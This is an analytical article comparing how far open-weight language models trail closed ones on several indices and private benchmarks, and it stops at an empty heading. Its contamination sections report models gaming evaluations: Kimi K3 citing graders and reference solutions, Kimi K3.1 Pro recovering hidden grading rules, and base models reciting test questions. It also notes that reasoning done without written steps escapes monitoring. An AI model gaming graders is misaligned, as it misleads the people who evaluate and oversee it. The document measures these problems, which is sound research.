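Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so a lag of four months seems surprisingly short. The frontier's average pace raises the same doubt. Since September 2024, the best closed models have gained about 14 ECI points a year:

8 points ÷ 14 points per year = 0.57 years, or nearly 7 months

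Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's tie rule, since the average without it was six months. Uneven releases can explain the remaining month.

Kimi K2.6 scored 151.0 in the September data. The first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.1 on 18 November 2025. Measured from that date, K2.6's lag was 156 days, or 5.1 months, on 23 April 2026, three days after its release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro the same day, with a score of 161.7. That left K2.6 10.7 points behind, which converts to a lag of 9.2 months at the average pace.

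Only about 6 of those 10.7 points represent ordinary progress over 156 days. Another 2.1 are the margin by which Gemini 3 Pro overshot K2.6's level. The other 2.6 arise because Gemini 3 Pro was about a point below the frontier's trend line and GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above it. The day before GPT-5.5 Pro's release, K2.6 trailed the best closed model by 7.6 points, or 6.5 months at the average pace. The release added almost three months to that figure, although the lag itself grew by only one day.

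If closed developers released models at regular intervals and stayed close to the trend, these effects would largely cancel out over several years, but Epoch AI's May estimate covered only five months.

A further problem is that new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested, because Epoch AI fits all the data together when it recalculates the index. Between the May and September data, K2.6 fell from 151.6 to 151.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 159.4 to 161.7, widening the gap between them from 7.8 points to 10.7.

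The calculation above divides a gap from May by a trend from September. In the May data, the frontier gained only about 12 points between the release of o3 in April 2025 and that of GPT-5.5 Pro a year later. At that pace, the 8-point gap corresponds to about eight months, so using the same edition for both the gap and the trend makes the disagreement larger.

Dividing the gap by the closed models' average rate of improvement gives an estimate of how long an open-weight developer would need to reach the current frontier at that rate, which is different from the lag.

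### Three models on two indices

yaroslavvb calculated lags from version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index. The table sets three of them beside the lags that the same formula gives with Epoch AI's September data. The model in brackets is the closed model that first reached the level.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Intelligence Index 4.1 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 months (Claude 3 Opus) | 3.5 months (o1-preview and o1-mini) |
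| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 months (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 8.5 months (GPT-5) |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months (GPT-5.4) | 6.9 months (Gemini 3 Pro) |

On the Intelligence Index, open-weight models seem to have caught up considerably since 2024. On the ECI, these three models suggest the opposite.

The 9.8-month figure for DeepSeek V3 is the least reliable, because models from 2024 score near the bottom of version 4.1's scale. The ECI keeps older benchmarks on which those models had middling scores, so it can separate them better.

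The two lags for DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to reconcile. Agent and coding tests made up 58% of version 4.1 of the index, and Chinese developers had trained their 2026 models heavily for such work. A recent open-weight model could therefore score like a recent closed model on that index but like an older one on a broader set of tests. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

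V4 Pro's 8.5-month lag is also partly due to a small score difference. It scored 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150.0. With about 1.1 more points, it would have passed both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. The first closed model above it would then have been Gemini 3 Pro, for a lag of 5.2 months. Epoch AI's tie rule would probably give a similar figure, since V4 Pro's interval includes GPT-5 Pro's score but ends below Gemini 3 Pro's.

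The lag also depends on the version of the Intelligence Index. yaroslavvb lists V4 Pro's 2.2 months as the smallest gap on record, but under version 4.0 the model would not have qualified for the list. It scored 52, and Kimi K2.6 had scored 54 four days earlier, so V4 Pro was not the best open-weight model. Its lag would also have been longer, at least 2.6 months, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53 on that version and was released 78 days before V4 Pro.

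Extrapolating such a series adds to the uncertainty. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) drew a straight line through past lags and projected that the gap would reach zero on that date. Doubleword made fun of the forecast, noted that it relied on a single measure, and repeated the exercise with 18 other measures from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind by Raschka's count.

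### The argument that each benchmark belongs to an era

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), who work with the research firm SemiAnalysis, reject measuring the gap with one set of benchmarks for all years in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. In their view, people design a benchmark to separate the models of the day. Developers then improve on it until nearly every good model scores close to the maximum, and attention moves to a new one. A fixed set of tests therefore measures the gap well in only one period.

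One composite index divides the history of language models into three eras and uses separate tests for each. On every test, the era's best result is set to 100 and the other models are scored relative to it. A model's index value is the average of its test scores, with each test weighted equally. The lag is the time open-weight models took to match an early closed leader of the era.

| Era | Some of the tests | Closed model to match | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
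|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | School mathematics, short programs, general knowledge | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | Competition mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agentic, from 2025 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSWE, web research, banking support | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

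The first gap-closing time in the table starts in March 2023, when OpenAI made GPT-3.5 Turbo available to developers. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time taken to close the gap halves with each era.

They also explain why the gap should open and close in cycles. A closed developer makes a research advance and builds a much better model. Other companies work out the method, copy it and catch up, sometimes helped by distillation, which means training on the stronger model's outputs. Then another advance starts a new cycle. At the start of the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 on their composite and Llama 2 70B scored 39.9, a gap of 35.8 points. When the second era began, DeepSeek-R1 was only 12.1 points behind.

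A model that catches up in this sense can still trail the frontier. When DeepSeek's updated R1 matched the first reasoning model in May 2025, OpenAI had already released o3.

Epoch AI's data support part of this account. The closed frontier gained about 6 points a year on the ECI before reasoning models arrived and 14 a year afterwards. The change came with o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, which is also when Cloutier and colleagues begin their second era. The gap between open and closed models has disappeared at times, as when Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

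The halving of the closing time between the second era and the third is less certain, because the ECI shows no such fall. On that index, the first version of DeepSeek-R1 had already passed o1-preview in January 2025, after 4.3 months, compared with 8.5 months on SemiAnalysis's tests. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months on both measures.

The two sources disagree even more about the first era. Epoch AI gives Llama 2 70B 113.6 points and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo 113.0, so the large initial gap disappears. But both scores have intervals about 12 points wide, and Cloutier and colleagues compared the two models on the same four tests, so their result is probably better evidence about that pair.

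The choice of closed model also affects the pattern. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on SemiAnalysis's agentic tests, but Cloutier and colleagues start the third era with Opus 4.5 because experts regarded it as the first reliable agent. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so with that comparison the closing time falls from 8.5 months to 6, a drop of well under half.

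Cloutier and colleagues answer one objection to their trend. Closed developers might now take longer over safety testing, which would delay their releases and make open-weight models seem to catch up faster. But OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. Even if Anthropic finished the first Mythos model in mid-February 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 only 114 days later.

### The case for one continuous scale

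The eras argument is a strong objection to giving 2026 tests to 2024 models, as the DeepSeek V3 result shows. It is a weaker objection to the ECI, which links tests from different periods. A school mathematics test barely distinguishes two models that both score 99%, and Epoch AI's fit accounts for this. Harder tests separate those models, while the old test still helps to rank earlier ones.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies the same idea to Artificial Analysis's data. It treats a test as new whenever a version change shifts most models' scores by a meaningful amount, then links the versions through models with results from several periods. GPT-4o alone has results on 17 such tests from 2024 to 2026. The resulting scale has correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 with the published index, but it can also compare models across versions.

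*Messier* (2026) provides another check. It fitted a simpler version of item response theory, without separate slopes, to a different collection of benchmark results and compared its ranking of 74 models with Epoch AI's. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was almost the same for programming and mathematics alone.

This agreement is good evidence that the ECI's broad ranking does not depend on Epoch AI's particular choice of tests, but it is weaker evidence for any individual lag. Two lists can agree well over 74 models of widely varying ability and still put neighbouring models in a different order, and one such difference can change a lag by months.

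A continuous scale also makes forecasting easier. An analyst who starts again with each era has only three completed episodes to work with, and may not recognise a new era until well after it has begun. With a continuous scale, the analyst can calculate a lag for any day and see whether the frontier is speeding up.

A composite index assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues call over-simplified. Open-weight developers can catch up in some skills much sooner than in others, and an overall score hides the difference. In September 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In October, its separate index of hacking skills gave a lag of six to seven months.

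## Why private tests show a larger lag than public ones

The owner of a private benchmark keeps the questions secret, so developers cannot train on them. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight models may do worse on such tests because their developers work harder than developers of closed models to raise scores on public benchmarks. Håvard Tveit Ihle's *How far behind are open models?* (LessWrong, May 2026), the most detailed comparison, found that the best open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

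### How Ihle measured the lag

Ihle, who runs the WeirdML benchmark, compared closed and open-weight models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Most of the benchmarks have a threshold at every five percentage points. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model crossing it. The study has about 110 of these lags, counting only thresholds that an open-weight model has since crossed.

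For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed thresholds on several benchmarks when it came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same thresholds when it came out 130 days (about 4.3 months) later, on 20 January 2025. This lag counts once for each benchmark where both models crossed the same threshold.

Few benchmarks have tested every important model, so a datapoint counts only if both models were plausibly the first of their kind to cross the threshold. Ihle rejects a datapoint if a missing model would probably have changed the wait significantly. When the same two models were the first to cross several thresholds on one benchmark, only one of those thresholds counts. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial decisions and gave its reasons, which are public along with the data. Ihle overruled some of these decisions, always to accept a datapoint that Opus had rejected.

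Ihle then drew one trend curve for the public tests and one for the private tests. Gaussian smoothing makes each point on a curve an average of the datapoints, with those closest in time weighted most heavily. The 90% bands around the curves come from bootstrapping, the repeated random sampling that Epoch AI also uses for its tie rule. A wide band means the curve depends heavily on a few datapoints. The bands do not account for errors that affect all the private tests in the same way.

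Both curves were lowest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and have risen since. The two groups have no benchmark in common, so their agreement is some evidence that the lag really grew. When Ihle included only Chinese open-weight models, the results were similar back to July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Before that, the Chinese models were further behind.

Ihle's earlier analysis, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025), shows how much the measured lag can depend on the test. R1 had passed o1-preview on the ECI after 4.3 months, but no open-weight model had caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models on WeirdML after 11 months.

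### The dispute over Kimi K2.5

A reader objected to a datapoint that put Kimi K2.5 ten months behind on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Moonshot released K2.5 on 27 January 2026. The earliest closed model the reader named as outscoring it was xAI's Grok 4, released on 9 July 2025. Counting from that date, K2.5 was 202 days, or 6.6 months, behind.

Ihle replied that K2.5 had also closed an older gap, as the first open-weight model to pass a lower score that a closed model had reached about ten months earlier. Ihle agreed that K2.5 itself was less than ten months behind the frontier, but argued that the ten-month wait ended by its release still had to be counted.

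Suppose closed models pass 20% on a test in January, 25% in April and 30% in July. No open-weight model reaches 20% until October, when one scores 31%. Raschka's method would give a lag of three months, because it uses only the new model's score. Ihle's method gives one lag for each of the three levels: nine, six and three months, which average six. Ihle's lags therefore tend to be longer than Raschka's, especially when open-weight models improve in large jumps.

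Ihle calls this measure backward-looking because it describes how long ago closed models first reached the level that open-weight models are reaching now. A forward-looking measure would describe how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed models, which nobody can observe yet. The backward-looking version dates the 4.3-month wait for R1 to January 2025, when it ended, and the forward-looking version dates it to September 2024, when it began. Dating each wait by its end lets Ihle compare the latest lags fairly with earlier ones, because no figure depends on an unfinished wait.

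The same reader asked about DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had no official ARC-AGI-2 score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had measured 46%, but its score for Claude Opus 4.6 was 63%, well below the official result of about 69%. Ihle preferred not to mix results from different settings. The reader calculated that an official score of 40% would add waits of about five months and of eight to nine months, and Ihle agreed. Ihle had expected V4 Pro to shorten the lag more than it had, and said scores like this could change the results. The lag measured on private tests therefore depends partly on which open-weight models the tests' owners have tested.

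### The two groups differ in more than secrecy

Ihle's study includes a check of who ran each benchmark and whether all models faced the same conditions.

| How comparable the scores are | Public benchmarks | Private benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator ran every model in the same way | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR time horizons |
| Mostly comparable, with reservations | Aider Polyglot, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, FictionLiveBench, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 |
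| Largely reported by developers or submitted by users | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench | None |

Developers can choose favourable settings when they test their own models. On Humanity's Last Exam, every open-weight datapoint comes from a developer's own score, while the scores on the official leaderboard all come from one set of conditions. This could shorten the lag measured on public tests even if no developer had trained on the questions. Comparing only the six benchmarks in the top row would remove this problem but leave far fewer datapoints.

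Private tests can also put open-weight models at a disadvantage. Ihle, METR and Epoch AI avoid sending their questions to Chinese developers, to keep them secret, and use other hosting companies that promise not to store data. Those companies sometimes make subtle errors in how they run a model, which lower its scores. Closed models don't have this problem because they run on their developers' own services.

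Some of the "private" questions have also reached closed developers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The ARC-AGI questions pass through companies' servers whenever someone tests a closed model. If that exposure raised any scores, closed models crossed score thresholds too early, and the lag measured on private tests looks longer than it is.

Luck can have a similar effect. The first model to cross a threshold has often had an unusually good run, and closed models have more chances to cross early because benchmark owners usually test more of them than open-weight models.

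### Contamination, practice and different skills

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which training can inflate a public score. "Benchleaking" is a form of contamination in which the test's own questions, answers or hidden grading rules enter the training data. In "benchmaxxing", the developer trains on similar tasks or adapts the model to the answer format without using the test questions. This is closer to a student practising on past papers, and it may also teach the model something useful.

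Private tests may also show a larger lag because they cover skills in which open-weight models are further behind. If so, publishing the questions would not immediately change the lag.

Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers rerun the models under new conditions.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Contamination | Open-weight models lose more than closed ones on new questions of the same kind and difficulty |
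| Practice on similar tasks | Open-weight models do well on close copies but lose more when the form of the task changes |
| Different skills | Open-weight models lose no more than closed ones on new questions, and public tests of the same skills show a long lag too |
| Faulty hosting | Open-weight models score higher on the same private test when their developer runs them |

Contamination and practice can be hard to separate even in an experiment. *Gaperon* (2025) describes English-French models that researchers deliberately trained on test questions. The models also improved on some tests left out of that training, by as much as 17 points on a set of healthcare questions. Contamination can therefore raise scores on new questions too, so a small drop from public to new questions does not prove that a model's training data were clean.

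### How researchers look for contamination

*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (Hasan, Babar and colleagues, 2025) showed how far contamination can raise a score. Small, old models trained directly on public test sets reached top positions on HELM, a well-known public leaderboard, but did poorly on other material.

Outsiders can rarely search a developer's training data, so they usually look for signs of memorisation in a model's answers. One method is to hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. The rest of the question gives few clues to the option's exact wording, so a match suggests that the model was trained on the question.

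*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) used this method and a similar one to test six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 513 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The researchers found signs of memorisation on 72.5% of the questions, but a separate search for matching text classed only 13.8% as contaminated. They estimated that contamination had raised accuracy by three to five percentage points, depending on the subject. Detection methods often disagree in this way. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies which concluded that no detection method works reliably across all types of contamination and stages of training.

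Qin and colleagues found stronger evidence in base models. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. It reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake in one of the original problems.

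They then marked every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first to last among four base models. The lower figure is probably too low, because ERNIE might have solved some of those questions anyway. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. It reproduced 0.8% of GSM8K and none of GPQA, the science test.

Contamination therefore varies widely between open-weight developers. DeepSeek's result is more relevant to Ihle's lags than ERNIE's, because DeepSeek's models have repeatedly been among the best open-weight releases. However, a model can fail to reproduce questions it trained on in this kind of test, so DeepSeek's low figures do not rule out contamination.

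Kimi K3.1 Pro shows signs of contamination in post-training. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 requires a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify vocal ranges. When Qin and colleagues prompted K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. An automatic judge found possible hidden rules in K3.1 Pro's output for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for Kimi K3. When the models solved tasks normally, the judge found them in 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for Kimi K3.

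This cannot explain Ihle's results, because Moonshot released K3.1 Pro five months after the study. But the problem was much rarer in K3, which suggests that the difference between public and private tests could grow.

Closed models also memorise test material. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, partly because of contamination (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, OpenAI got its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to repeat some of the original fixes from memory. Outsiders can't run Qin and colleagues' base-model test on these models because their developers don't release the base versions. Contamination is therefore easier to find in open-weight models, even if it is equally common in closed ones.

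Some training may teach a model to satisfy graders without teaching it any particular answers. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that K3 referred to a grader, a reference solution or the design of the test in about 61% of its runs on biology tasks, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5. On a separate biosecurity test, K3 did this about as often when the researchers removed every mention of evaluation. But runs with such references tended to score lower on LatchBio's tests, so making them did not help K3 there.

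### Public questions against new ones

The most direct check for inflated scores is to compare results on public questions with results on new, equivalent ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines an inflation gap for each model:

inflation gap = score on public tasks − score on matched unpublished tasks

If the gap were the same size for open-weight and closed models, the lag would be roughly unchanged, so the gap must be larger for open-weight models to explain Ihle's result.

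The midpoint of Ihle's range for the lag on private tests is nine months, and the midpoint of the range for public tests is five. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, that four-month difference equals about 4.7 ECI points. Around the middle of the scale, this corresponds to 9 percentage points on a benchmark with a slope as gentle as WeirdML's and 24 on one as steep as ARC-AGI. If inflated public scores explained the whole difference, the inflation would have to be roughly 9 to 24 percentage points larger for open-weight models than for closed ones.

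Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, made the cleanest comparison. They wrote 1,000 tasks in which an agent must find and use the right software tools, then randomly assigned half to a public set and half to a private one. Random assignment makes the two halves equally difficult, apart from chance. Other researchers kept the original tasks but changed the grading, or wrote new tasks that were also harder:

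- *SWE-ABS* (2026) kept the tasks of SWE-bench Verified but added stricter checks of the answers.
- MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE. Qin and colleagues ran two open-weight models on both versions.
- Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced an earlier set of programming tasks with new ones from more projects.

| Comparison | Points lost by closed models | Points lost by open-weight models |
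|---|---|---|
| Bandi and colleagues: public to private half | OpenAI 8.4, Google 5.2, Anthropic 4.8 | 3.8 on average |
| *SWE-ABS*: original to stricter grading | 16.9 on average | 17.2 on average |
| MaxxBench: original to changed tasks | Not tested by Qin and colleagues | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro 15.8 |
| Cognition: version 1.1 to version 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 9.1, GPT-6 Astra 10.5, Grok 4.7 19.0, Gemini 4 Argon 21.2 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 24.6, Kimi K3 26.5 |

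On MCP-Atlas, closed models lost more than open-weight ones on the private half, the opposite of what we would expect if contamination explained the larger lag. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.8 points higher on the private half than on the public half. The public half may have been slightly easier by chance, but that would have helped all the models by roughly the same amount. The result covers only three open-weight models and one kind of task, but it is strong evidence against assuming that open-weight developers always gain more from public questions.

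The *SWE-ABS* averages cover 11 closed and three open-weight models. Both groups' scores fell by almost the same amount, so lenient grading probably doesn't explain the larger lag on private tests. This comparison cannot measure contamination because the questions stayed the same.

The MaxxBench drops are large, even though DeepSWE was designed to make contamination unlikely. According to Epoch AI, its tasks were written from scratch and the solutions were never added to the public projects. K3.1 Pro led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points in Amazon's DeepSWE results, which is less than half the number of points K3.1 Pro lost in Qin and colleagues' test. If Opus 5.5 lost much less on the changed tasks, it would score higher than K3.1 Pro on them. But the changes might have made the tasks harder for every model, and Qin and colleagues tested no closed models that could show whether they did.

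Cognition's results fit the idea that open-weight models do worse on unfamiliar work. Kimi K3's score fell 17.4 points more than Opus 5.5's, well within the range from the rough calculation. But it fell only 5.3 points more than Gemini 4 Argon's, so not all closed models kept their scores. The new tasks were also considerably harder, with reference solutions that changed 89% more lines of code on average. A weaker model can lose more points on harder tasks even if it never trained on the old ones.

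*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers made a second version of a public question-answering test and used four statistical tests to check that the two were similar. Some models still scored up to 16 points higher on the public version. Contamination is a natural explanation, but the public version may also have been easier in a way the statistical tests missed. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to include models trained before the public questions came out.

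### How far to trust the longer figure

Ihle's private tests include many unfamiliar puzzles and research-level problems, while the public ones focus more on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. When Ihle sorted the benchmarks by skill, the reasoning group had the longest lag. All three tests in that group were private, so we cannot tell how much of the lag comes from the tests being private and how much from the skill they measure.

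Results from other tests suggest that the lag depends partly on the skill being tested. In April 2026, Interconnects AI described WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, both in Ihle's private group, as among a few unusual tests on which open-weight models were very far behind, while they did unexpectedly well on many others. Open-weight models can also do well on private tests of professional work. Gradient, an investment firm, reported that Kimi K3 came third, behind Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, on the Vals Index, which uses private questions from fields such as finance, law and healthcare.

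The difference between Ihle's two figures is good evidence that public benchmarks miss some weaknesses of open-weight models, so a buyer with unusual tasks should not assume a lag of four to six months. But the difference does not prove that open-weight developers trained on test questions, and the MCP-Atlas result makes it unlikely that leaked questions explain all of it. Ihle's figures also do not show that open-weight models are eight to ten months behind at everything, because the private tests cover a narrow set of skills and have their own problems.

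A larger version of the MCP-Atlas experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly split several benchmarks in half, publish one half of each, and wait until developers had trained new models. They would then run the open-weight models both on their developers' services and through outside hosts. If open-weight models trailed by the same amount on both halves, keeping questions secret would not explain the larger lag on private tests.

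## Testing pretraining by making a model answer without written reasoning

A lag measured on a composite index or a private test reflects both pretraining and post-training. To estimate how far an open-weight developer trails in pretraining alone, an evaluator needs a test that post-training affects less. One candidate is the no-CoT test, in which the model must answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning.

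The argument for this test is that reinforcement learning mostly improves written reasoning, so a model's immediate answers should depend more on its pretraining. Outsiders can't check this inference directly without the closed models' base versions, but several results give indirect evidence about it.

### Why an immediate answer might reflect pretraining

A language model produces each token by running the text through a fixed number of layers, a process called a forward pass. A model that writes out its reasoning can record intermediate results and use them in later passes, so a long calculation can extend over thousands of passes. A model that must answer immediately has to fit every step of the calculation into its layers.

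For example, how many ways can the police handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs? The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five, and the next has three, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105. Claude Opus 4.5 got this right without writing any steps.

In reasoning models, the attempts rewarded during reinforcement learning contain long stretches of written reasoning. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of training for mathematics, found that the largest gains came when the model learned to choose better among strategies. Those strategies had to be in the pretraining data already, and the researchers did not see reinforcement learning produce new ones.

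*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model solved only after reinforcement learning. The base model succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts at these problems, but with 64 attempts at each, it solved all 29 at least once. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the model reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. But when the researchers continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they describe as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

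Both studies support the idea that reinforcement learning draws heavily on what a model learned in pretraining. But they measured written reasoning, so they don't show that reinforcement learning does not change the answers a model gives without it.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) gives some indirect support for that second step. The researchers fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asked questions that required combining two facts without written reasoning. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was a real fact of the kind they learn in pretraining. Facts a model learns late in training seem harder to use in an immediate answer. But fine-tuning on invented facts differs greatly from large-scale reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

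### Switching off the thinking mode is not enough

Many models have a thinking mode, in which they reason in a separate block before the visible answer. Switching it off does not create a no-CoT test, because the model can still write out its steps in the answer.

Ma, He and colleagues (2025) prompted a reasoning model to skip its thinking block. Given the same number of tokens, it did better without the block than with it on seven sets of hard problems, including mathematical proofs and programming. However, the model could still write out a full solution. With thinking switched off, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its reasoning as long comments in its Python tool and lost very little accuracy on the research problems in FrontierMath.

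The same difficulty affects attempts to isolate the effects of reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, and attributes o1's much better science and mathematics scores to training on chains of thought, with little extra computing power. Epoch's analysts suggested that about half the benefit of such training remains when the thinking mode is off. This doesn't necessarily show that reinforcement learning greatly improves immediate answers, because the trained model's visible reasoning was still about twice as long as the base model's. A no-CoT test therefore has to restrict the visible answer as well as turn off the thinking mode.

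### Greenblatt's 907 problems

In December 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published a test that makes models answer without written reasoning. He was more interested in safety than in open-weight models, since people cannot monitor reasoning that a model never writes down. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) describes his problems, prompts and scores.

Greenblatt first needed problems whose answers the models had not memorised. He rejected three sources: MATH, a widely used collection of competition problems; the AMC, a series of American school contests; and the AIME, the harder exam for students who do well in the AMC. Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80–90% of these problems correctly, and its success rate did not depend on their difficulty. A model working out the answers should have done worse on harder problems, so Greenblatt took the result as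 strong evidence of contamination.

His own set has 907 problems. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, a contest for American middle-school pupils, and about 250 from Hungarian secondary-school competitions. About 40 come from the latest HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. It took place after the models' training data ended. Most of the problems require only basic algebra and arithmetic. In all three groups, Opus 4.5 did steadily worse as estimated difficulty rose.

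Contamination could still affect the results. Greenblatt thinks it most likely that most of the problems are in the models' pretraining data, but usually without the answer on the same page. He also suspects that more than 2% of the answers in his key are wrong, partly because Opus 4.5 extracted the problems from PDF files and he did little checking. He keeps the problem set private.

Each prompt starts with ten example problems and their answers, without any working, laid out as earlier turns of the conversation. The model then receives a new problem and an instruction to reply with only the number.

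Some prompts also repeat the problem or add filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, before the model answers. Opus 4.5 scored as follows:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Problem shown once, immediate answer | 45.2% |
| Problem shown five times, immediate answer | 51.2% |
| Problem followed by filler up to 300, immediate answer | 51.0% |
| Up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning | 90.6% |

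Without written reasoning, Opus 4.5 therefore got about half as many problems right.

The repeats and the filler add no information, but each extra token gives the network another place to do part of the calculation. A reader suggested that the gain might instead come from the prompt's wording, which could signal that the task called for a careful answer. Greenblatt tested this by telling Opus 4.5 that filler would follow and then leaving it out. The model scored 45.8%, almost the same as with the plain prompt. With filler but no explanation of it, the model scored 50.4%, so the extra tokens produced nearly all of the gain.

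### Converting the scores to a time horizon

The percentage of correct answers depends on how many easy problems the set contains. To get a more meaningful unit, Greenblatt used the method from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on time horizons.

The method needs an estimate of how long each problem takes a person. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5, with thinking allowed, estimate the time for a typical student who had qualified for the AIME. He then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, which we can write as:

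p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of solving a problem that takes a person t minutes, h is the model's time horizon (the value of t at which p is 50%), and β sets how quickly p falls as problems get longer. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 3.5 minutes would solve 67% of problems that take 1.75 minutes and 33% of those that take 7 minutes.

ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5. This fits the raw results, since Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems with estimated times of three to four minutes when it saw each problem five times. Greenblatt also found that the no-CoT horizon of the best models had been doubling every nine months.

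On software tasks, METR found that models' time horizons doubled about every seven months, and later tests put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours. These horizons are not comparable with Greenblatt's, because METR's models could reason at length and use tools, and the human times came from different people doing different work. But the two doubling times suggest that models improved somewhat more slowly at answering immediately than at long agent tasks.

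### Converting a time horizon to a lag

If the frontier's horizon doubles every nine months, then m months of progress multiply it by 2^(m/9). Solving for m gives the time between two horizons on the trend:

lag = 9 × log2(reference horizon ÷ open model's horizon)

In this example, the reference model is Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes. If an open-weight model has a horizon of 1.75 minutes, the ratio is 2, its base-2 logarithm is 1, and the lag is 9 months. If the open-weight model's horizon is 2.5 minutes instead, the ratio is 1.4, the logarithm is 0.485, and the lag is about 4.4 months.

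These lags assume that both models came out on the same day. Usually the open-weight model comes out later, and the analyst must add the time between the two releases. If the model with the 2.5-minute horizon came out on 24 February 2026, three months after Opus 4.5, its total lag would be 4.4 + 3 = 7.4 months. The analyst would get the same answer by projecting the trend forward to February, when the frontier's horizon would be about 4.4 minutes, and putting that number into the formula.

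Small errors in the horizon have a large effect on the estimated lag. If the open-weight model's horizon is estimated 20% too low, the lag comes out 2.9 months too long. Greenblatt found that repeats lengthened the horizon by roughly 0.4 doublings, or a factor of 1.3, among models that can use them. Using repeats for the reference model but not for the open-weight one would therefore add even more to the lag, about 3.6 months.

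Sampling error also adds uncertainty. With 907 problems, the 95% margin on a score near 50% is about three percentage points either way. Claude Opus 4 scored 42.3% with five copies of each problem, and Opus 4.5 scored 51.2% six months later, a gain of about 1.5 points a month. At that rate, three points correspond to about two months. The uncertainty in a comparison between two models is smaller than their separate margins suggest, because all the models answered the same problems.

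### The results for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3

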